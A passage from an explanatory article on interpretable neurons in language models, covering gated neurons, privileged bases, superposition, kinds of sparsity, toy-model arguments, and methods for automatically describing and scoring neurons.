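# Sparsity and interpretable neurons in language models

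## Neurons, features and the kinds of sparsity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each token and update it through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network represent. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a small unit that outputs one number per token. But many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated to each other, which makes their outputs hard to interpret.

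Sparsity means that most of a set of numbers are zero, or small enough to ignore. Researchers have proposed several forms of sparsity to get units that each have one meaning. Some train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a few active units out of a large set. Others train the language model itself to use few neurons at a time, or few connections. In 2026 several groups argued that ordinary neurons can be interpreted with much less help from such methods than the field had assumed. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of a sparse autoencoder.

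### What a neuron computes

A transformer carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons, work on one token at a time. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream would have about 16,000 neurons per layer.

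A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, after a normalisation step has rescaled them. It passes that sum through a nonlinear function, and the result is the neuron's activation. Then it adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the activation. In older models the nonlinear function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Writing $x$ for the normalised stream and leaving out bias terms, a ReLU neuron adds

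$$\max(0,\; w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $w_{\text{in}}$ holds the neuron's input weights and $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector. Both stay fixed after training, so the text affects only how much of $w_{\text{out}}$ the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a vector that pushes the model's output in some direction) that the context switches on.

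Most recent open models use a more complicated neuron, SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream and multiplies them, after passing one through a function named Swish. In the per-neuron form that Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, use, it adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

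Other papers, such as *Prox* (2026), use "up" for the input weights and "down" for the output weights. Swish is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The first factor thus works roughly as a gate, open when $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is positive and nearly shut when it is negative.

### Two poles and four sign combinations

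A ReLU neuron can add its output vector or do nothing. A SwiGLU neuron can also subtract it, because $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ can take either sign while the gate is open. Four cases follow, which are easiest to see with numbers:

| Gate sum | Input sum | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | adds much of the output vector |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts much of it |
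| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little |

A neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. Some studies count poles rather than neurons, because a neuron may do one job when it adds its vector and another when it subtracts it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which set off much of the recent argument about neurons, counts poles.

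The choice of which pole to call "positive" is arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Every activation changes sign, but the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. The signs of activations therefore can't be meaningfully compared across neurons.

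Even a single pole of a neuron, its positive or negative activations, can mix different behaviours. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds closely to the word "again". Both of its reading vectors point away from "again". The gate sum was positive and the input sum negative 67.7% of the time, usually before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead", although the two reading vectors are similar enough that one would expect the sums to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. The recognisable "again" cases, such as the token "once" in "once again", occurred when both sums were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The activation is then positive, as it is when both sums are positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the both-positive cases. Someone who looked only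 at the strongest positive and negative activations would have missed what the neuron does for "again".

### Why single neurons are worth a look

A layer's activations form a vector, and you can describe a vector in any coordinate system. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the idea of a privileged basis to explain why the neurons should be a better coordinate system than some rotated set of axes. A privileged basis is a set of axes that something in the architecture makes special. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity does this because it acts on each neuron's number separately.

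Reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer doesn't affect what the layer computes, but rotating their weighted sums before the ReLU and rotating back afterward generally does. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same is true of SwiGLU, which multiplies its two sums neuron by neuron.

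The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and add to it through matrices. If $R$ is a rotation, one can replace $x$ by $Rx$, every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$ and every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$. Since $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, every neuron gets the same sums and the model makes the same predictions, but the stream's coordinates hold different numbers. Some normalisation layers are a small exception because they treat coordinates slightly differently. So there is little reason to expect coordinate 512 of the stream to stand for anything, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also notes.

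In trained models, however, some stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, whereas arbitrary axes should spread a large value over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. Using a normalisation that does not depend on the choice of axes did not remove them. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the ordinary model, and the outliers disappeared from the stream's coordinates but remained in those the layers compute in. A model can evidently perform well without special stream coordinates. The researchers suspected that the outliers came from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which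 rescales the update to each weight separately.

Later work makes that suspicion more plausible. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's path depends on the coordinate system because Adam squares the gradient entry by entry, and this squaring does not commute with rotation. The paths of plain gradient descent and Muon, a newer algorithm, do not depend on the coordinate system. Singh's experiments concern rotations inside attention heads and other factored matrices, so they support the mechanism but do not establish where the stream's outliers come from.

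The special coordinates look like a by-product of how people train transformers, so they give no good reason to read the stream one coordinate at a time. The most direct evidence is a model without them, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. It has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens using the Muon optimiser, a normalisation with one shared scale, and an extra projection next to the embeddings. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a bell curve, was 0.04, compared with 1818.56 for a standard model. Muon alone was not enough to remove the special coordinates.

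There is better reason to look for concepts in individual neurons, because neurons have a privileged basis. However, this does not guarantee that any neuron will match a concept.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents, whether or not any single neuron matches it. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Most people would call it monosemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presents a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged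 by subject matter, this neuron is polysemantic.

Yet the Llama neuron pushes the output towards "John" in both cases, through its negative pole. Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on the observer's method and on what they count as one concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also argues that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation they support.

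Superposition may explain why one neuron can take part in several features. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, some neurons must take part in more than one. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks use superposition under some conditions, but left open how far the result applies to real models.

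The inference does not run backwards, from a polysemantic neuron to superposition. There are several other ways to get one:

- The features may be few enough to fit but lie at an angle to the neurons. A network can compute a product from the identity $ab = \tfrac{1}{4}[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2]$. A neuron that helps with $(a+b)^2$ will respond to a large $a$ and to a large $b$, although there are only two quantities and two dimensions to hold them.
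- The model may not represent the features as directions at all, in which case no list of directions, however long, will separate them.
- A neuron may have grown from one use into neighbouring ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", a phrase that no longer contains "iy".
- The tools may be too weak. Some apparently unrelated jobs of the *Titanic* neuron turned out to be places where "boat" was the next word, which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.
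- The architecture may be at fault. Cammarata reports that the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no readable neurons, and that 99 to 100% became readable after changes to the architecture alone, with the same size and training data.

These explanations can all be true of different neurons in the same model, but they call for different remedies. If features lie at an angle to the axes, some rotation of the activations will give each feature its own axis. Under superposition there are more features than axes, so no rotation can do this, and separating the features requires a larger set of units than the model has. A case like "boat" may need only a better tool.

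### Four things called sparsity

Writers on this subject use "sparse" for at least four properties. They are easy to confuse, and different methods act on them.

- Features can be rare in the data. Few texts mention the *Titanic*, so a feature for it is absent on nearly every token. Toy models set this rarity by hand; in a real model it depends on the text.
- Few units can be active on any one token, which is activation sparsity. Sparse autoencoders impose it on their own units, and top-k activation, a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and zeroes the rest, can impose it on a model's neurons.
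- Each unit can be active on few tokens. Measures of neuron specialisation look for a version of this, and analysts impose it after training when they discard a neuron's weak activations.
- Few connection weights can be nonzero, which is weight sparsity. Pruning and weight-sparse training impose it.

Active neurons are easy to count in a ReLU model because inactive ones output exactly zero. In modern models that use SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so it is more useful to measure how many activations matter. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This second result describes when a given neuron matters, rather than how many neurons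 matter at once.

The fraction of neurons active on each token and the fraction of tokens that activate each neuron have the same average. If each token activates exactly 320 of a layer's 4,096 neurons (7.8%), the average neuron is active on 7.8% of tokens. But the same 320 neurons might be active every time while the other 3,776 never are, and in that case no neuron distinguishes one text from another. Limiting the number of active units per token therefore does not by itself produce selective units. Something in the training must also spread activity across them.

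Weight sparsity does not determine how often a neuron is active. A neuron with two nonzero input weights may be active on every token, and one with thousands may be active on one token in a million. Having few weights does leave fewer connections to trace. It also makes the coordinates of the residual stream privileged. An ordinary model's residual stream can be rotated, with its weights adjusted to match, without changing its predictions. In a weight-sparse model the same rotation would fill in the zeros in the weight matrices, so it makes sense to ask what each of the original coordinates means.

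## Why sparsity might give a neuron one meaning

### Rare features and packing

The usual argument for sparsity starts from a small model that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. On any given input, a feature is either absent, and so zero, or takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

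$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$, and $b$ holds a bias for each output. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The presence of one feature changes the reconstruction of another unless their columns are at right angles. This effect is called interference.

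In one experiment, a model had five hidden dimensions in which to store 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present on every input, the model stored the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the model stored more than five, at first by putting less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the features were.

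A smaller case with two equally important features and one hidden dimension shows why rarity matters. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the biases are zero for now.

The model can store one feature and ignore the other, with $W = [1, 0]$. Its output for the ignored feature is always zero. The square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the average loss is $p/3$.

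The model can also store both features in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. The hidden number is then $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is present, at 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct because the ReLU removes the −0.7. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6 when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. The expected squared error over the two outputs is therefore $2 \cdot p^2 \cdot 1/6 = p^2/3$.

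| Chance that a feature is present | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Biases matter mostly for common features. With a bias, the model can output the ignored feature's average value, $p/2$, instead of zero, which lowers the expected squared error of storing one feature to $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.1$ the error falls only from 0.033 to 0.031, but when $p$ is above 4/7 it is lower than the error of the opposite pair in the table. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first and the biases are zero, storing both gives a lower weighted error only when $p$ is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues varied rarity and importance in trained models of this size and found that the best arrangement switched abruptly from one to another.

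### From directions to neurons

The hidden activations in this model have no privileged basis, so they aren't like the neurons of an MLP layer. The researchers therefore added a second ReLU, on the hidden layer, and trained models with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron stored one feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to store several, and some models had neurons of both kinds.

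That model barely needed its hidden ReLU, which the researchers considered a serious weakness. They therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. In a network with 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron responded to only one feature when features were common. When features were rare enough, the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

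In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones would come from a mixture of features. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition and the mixture of clean and shared neurons were likely to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the exact geometry.

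### Why sparse activations could undo the packing

When features are rare in the data, the toy model shares its dimensions among them. Researchers propose sparse activations as a remedy for this sharing. The proposal is compatible with the toy model's result because activation sparsity is a property of how a network represents the data, not of the data itself.

For example, the toy model packed five features, each present 5% of the time, into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. At most one corner can lie on an axis, so at least four of the five features give both hidden units nonzero values. With five units, each feature could have its own, and a feature appearing alone would activate only that unit. A penalty on active units therefore favours one unit per feature if there are enough units. With only two, the same penalty would push the model to drop features.

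Because the features are rarely present, they can also be recovered afterwards. Two numbers can't generally determine five unknowns, but if only one feature is present, the point's direction shows which feature it is and its distance from the centre shows the value. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) connects this to compressed sensing, the mathematical problem of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements.

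Elhage and colleagues proposed three strategies:

- Train a model that has no superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations was enough, though the loss rose.
- Train an ordinary model, then look for a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions, such that only a few are active on each input. Sparse autoencoders do this.
- Reduce superposition somewhat during training and decode the rest afterwards. A small reduction should cost very little, since training ends near the point where slightly more or less superposition makes no difference to the loss.

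The researchers expected that removing superposition entirely would make a language model of a given size much worse. Models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and giving every such feature its own neuron would take a great many neurons. But most of those neurons would be idle on any one token, so the researchers suggested that a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some blocks of its neurons on each token, might be able to have enough neurons without needing too much computation.

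### When a sparse neuron still has several meanings

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by making activations sparse. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

The explanation involves cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. On each token, the loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose the data have four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, so the model can make only two different predictions.

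- If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it is on. When it is off, the model gives the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron fires on A and on B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, each with probability 1/2. The average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. More generally, if the neuron fires on a fraction $f$ of inputs, the loss in this example is

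$$\ln 4 + f\ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)$$

This is lowest at $f = 1/2$. A single on/off neuron is most useful when it splits the data evenly, which a rare feature can't do by itself.

The result depends on several conditions, which one can vary:

- **Frequency.** If A makes up half the data and the others a sixth each, firing on A alone gives 0.55 and firing on A and B gives 0.61. The monosemantic neuron is then better.
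- **The number of neurons.** Three neurons, with at most one on at a time, have four possible states. That is enough to give A, B and C a neuron each, leave all three off for D, and bring the loss to zero. Without the limit on active neurons, two would do, one firing on A and B and the other on A and C, and both would be polysemantic.
- **What the features predict.** If A and B lead to the same token, a neuron that fires on both gives a loss of 0.35, while one that fires on A and C gives 0.69. Training then favours grouping features with similar consequences, and an observer might well call such a group one concept.
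- **The loss.** If the model instead minimises the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest), both of the original neurons score exactly 0.5.

The example shows that sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic neurons when features outnumber the states available to represent them. Sparsity can still help, since the limit on activity rules out the mixed code in the case with three neurons. Bricken and colleagues went further, partly because of their experiments, and don't believe that changes to the architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, which avoids this particular problem by training on squared error, to get more interpretable units from a small language model.

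### Specialised neurons in small networks

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) reported neurons with one meaning in networks that had no sparsity rule. The networks were small MLPs, not language models. Each had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and was trained with squared error to predict a single number from 60 input numbers.

The inputs came from 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 coordinates showed which cluster an input belonged to. In cluster 3, for example, coordinate 3 was close to 1 and the other 24 of these were close to 0. Of the next 25 coordinates, only one affected the answer in each cluster. In cluster 3, the answer was a curved function of coordinate 28, such as a sine, plus a little noise. The last ten coordinates were irrelevant. The networks were never given the cluster labels.

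They used two scores. The specialisation score looks at a neuron's input weights $w_j$. For cluster $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the direction that identifies the cluster and $v_c$ the direction that determines the answer, both of length one. Then

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2 + (w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if all of the neuron's weight lies in one cluster's two directions, and the researchers called a neuron specialised if it scored 0.9 or above. In gated networks, the neuron's gate weights and input weights both had to score at least 0.9 for the same cluster.

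The monosemanticity score is a neuron's average squared activation on inputs from its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on each of the 25 clusters. A neuron that responds equally to every cluster scores 0.04, and one that responds only to its own scores 1.

The table gives averages over three training runs. GELU is similar to ReLU but smooth, and ReGLU is a gated neuron like SwiGLU, but with a ReLU as the gate. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of a measure of importance. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it, so it is approximate.

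| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Mean monosemanticity of specialised neurons | Score above 1/2 (% of specialised) | Specialised with score above 1/2 (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 | 41 |

Randomly reoriented weights gave essentially no specialised neurons, so chance doesn't explain the specialisation. It also persisted when the clusters no longer lined up with the coordinate axes.

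But specialisation didn't guarantee monosemanticity. GELU had the largest share of specialised neurons, and more than half of them got most of their activation from other clusters. The set-up suggests why. Coordinate 28 determines the answer only in cluster 3, but it varies just as much in the other 24. A neuron that depends only on coordinate 28 has a perfect specialisation score and still responds to inputs from every cluster. To be monosemantic, it must also use coordinate 3 to stay inactive outside its cluster. A ReGLU neuron can do this with its gate, which can shut completely, unlike a SwiGLU gate. If the gate opens only when coordinate 3 is above 0.5, it will be shut on almost every input from another cluster. This may be why ReGLU's specialised neurons are so much more monosemantic than the others.

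These results are consistent with the four-feature example. The networks had about 160 neurons per cluster, so neurons weren't scarce, and squared error doesn't favour mixed neurons in the way cross-entropy can. Each input also belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas a token has many features at once. Abedsoltan and colleagues give a reason why training might produce specialised neurons without any pressure towards sparsity. As the number of clusters grew, their MLPs needed fewer examples to learn than a method that looks for a single small set of directions for all the data.

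### Whether superposition reaches the neurons

The case for larger sets of units assumes that MLP neurons are in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that they mostly aren't. On this view, a well-trained transformer near full capacity has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons, and a model with spare capacity doesn't need it in either place.

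One reason is that many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. A model with 32 layers, 16,384 neurons per layer and a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 524,000 neurons, or 128 for each dimension of the stream.

Another reason is noise. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, an earlier post that Linsefors co-wrote, works through the mathematics for a network that runs many small circuits on shared neurons. When a circuit is active, a little of its signal leaks into inactive circuits that use some of the same neurons. In the next layer, the leaked signals come back to the active circuits as noise. If the network has $D$ neurons per layer, each circuit needs $d$ of them and $z$ circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

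$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, so computing with packed features is far more expensive than storing them.

Suppose a model has 16,000 neurons and each circuit needs four. If circuits don't share neurons, the model can have 4,000 circuits. If they do, the formula allows 160,000 circuits when ten are active at once, but only 1,600 when 100 are active, which is fewer than without sharing. Noise therefore counts against superposition only if a model uses many circuits at the same time.

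Linsefors also thinks that a network could correct the errors, but that doing so would probably not be worthwhile. The remaining reason is that VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer working parts in MLP layers than there were neurons. However, the number of parts found may depend on the method as well as on the model.

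The theory does not rule out the opposite view. The formula describes one hand-designed construction without a residual stream, and training might find a better one. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, any network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ features. This bound still allows far more features than neurons.

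It is harder to say whether training produces such networks, partly because writers use "computation in superposition" to mean different things. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses the term for computation on features that are already in superposition in the input. Most of the toy studies use it to mean that a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, an apparent example of computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced the network's advantage to an unintended feature of the design, which mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

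A later version of the task, described in *Compressed Computation Under Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), leaves out the mixing and does seem to work. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the functions well and ignored the others. When trained on error raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. It used five to seven neurons for each function, so each neuron served ten to fourteen functions on average. Every exponent tested above 2 gave the same kind of solution.

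This shows that training can produce shared neurons of the kind Linsefors doubts, but the network has only one hidden layer and about two features present at a time. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so this experiment can't test the argument about noise. It also doesn't show what cross-entropy would favour in a deep model.

Factual knowledge poses a different problem for Linsefors, because language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building, without training, an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts. Storing $F$ facts takes on the order of $F \log F$ parameters, which is the best possible rate. An ungated layer with 16,384 neurons and a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 134 million weights, so it could hold millions of facts.

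Whether a layer that holds more facts than it has neurons is using superposition depends partly on the definition. *Computation in Superposition* (2026) treats a similar memory task as superposition, and describes a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names. But one could also say that the neurons look up each answer jointly and that no single fact is a feature. On that reading, the layer need not represent more features than it has neurons.

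If Linsefors is right, neurons could still be polysemantic, since the neuron in the example fired on both A and B without superposition. But there would be less reason to describe an MLP layer with more units than it has neurons. It would make more sense to study what the inputs to each neuron have in common. Cammarata does this in arguing that the field misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons.

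## How researchers test whether a unit has one meaning

Cammarata argues that researchers have misread neurons. Whether they have depends partly on the tests they use. A unit fires on a token when its activation is above some threshold, and most tests compare the tokens a unit fires on with a concept. Others change the unit's activation and check whether the model's output changes. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results. For example, a unit might fire on every French word even though the rest of the model doesn't use the unit's activation.

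### Reading the strongest activations

In the simplest test, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, records a neuron's activation on every token, and reads the passages with the highest activations, often the top 20. If the passages have something in common, the researcher uses it as the neuron's label.

The 20 passages that activate a neuron most strongly can easily mislead researchers about what it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in 16 of its top 20 passages from a collection of 10 billion tokens, it fired inside German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those passages would have thought the neuron had one narrow meaning, and a different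 collection of text might have suggested a different one.

### Scoring a written description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the reading and the checking. They applied their method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

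1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these to GPT-4 with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the description to a simulator, which is again GPT-4. It sees some text but not the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

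The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

The correlation between two sets of values is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain no strong activations. The researchers therefore also used "top-and-random" samples, which combine strongly activating passages with random ones.

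OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the number above 0.8 as about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models.

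A low score does not show that a neuron is polysemantic. The description may be poor, the simulator may misapply it, or the neuron may respond to one thing that is hard to describe briefly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than human-written ones.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in a layer's activations that were easier to describe than its neurons. They alternated between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations better. In layer 10, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search selected them for their scores, while the neurons were unselected.

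### Better descriptions since 2023

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. They generated many candidates for each description, kept the one with the highest simulation score, and trained the describing model on these top-scoring descriptions. They also trained a small model to act as the simulator. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

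Generating many candidate descriptions makes a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five candidates, involving things like "technical information" and capital letters, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A researcher who had only one of the first four might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

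On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those written by a human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. The average in the 2023 work was 0.151, but the two studies used different models and texts, so the difference is not all due to better descriptions. Scores also depend on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger model that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A simulation score is therefore useful for comparing descriptions under the same conditions, but there is no threshold above which a neuron counts as understood.

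These descriptions still mostly cover the strongest activations, because 20 of the 25 passages used to choose each one were top-activating. Choi and colleagues note that neurons can contribute heavily to an output at activations well below that range. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on text with no biblical content.

One description may be too few for a polysemantic neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model list everything a neuron might respond to, based on its top passages, then split the list into single conditions and group similar ones. The system then rewrites each group's description up to five times, using the description's simulation score as a guide. Rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Some gain was to be expected, because the system used the same score to choose its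 rewrites.

NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models. These are poor estimates of polysemanticity because Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer, and some of the "meanings" overlap. For one Llama neuron, the older method gave a single description, the names of certain American college towns. NeuronScope gave three that look like narrower and broader versions of one concept: the town name "Rolla", towns known for their institutions, and towns anywhere in the world.

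### Checking when a neuron fires

A description can fail in two ways. The neuron may fire where the concept is absent, or fail to fire where it is present. With the neuron as the detector, precision is the share of its firings where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

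Huang and colleagues took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron fires on everything that fits its description and on nothing else. To check whether it fires on everything that fits, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them in sentences. To check whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted. They treat the description as the detector; treating the neuron as the detector instead would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged.

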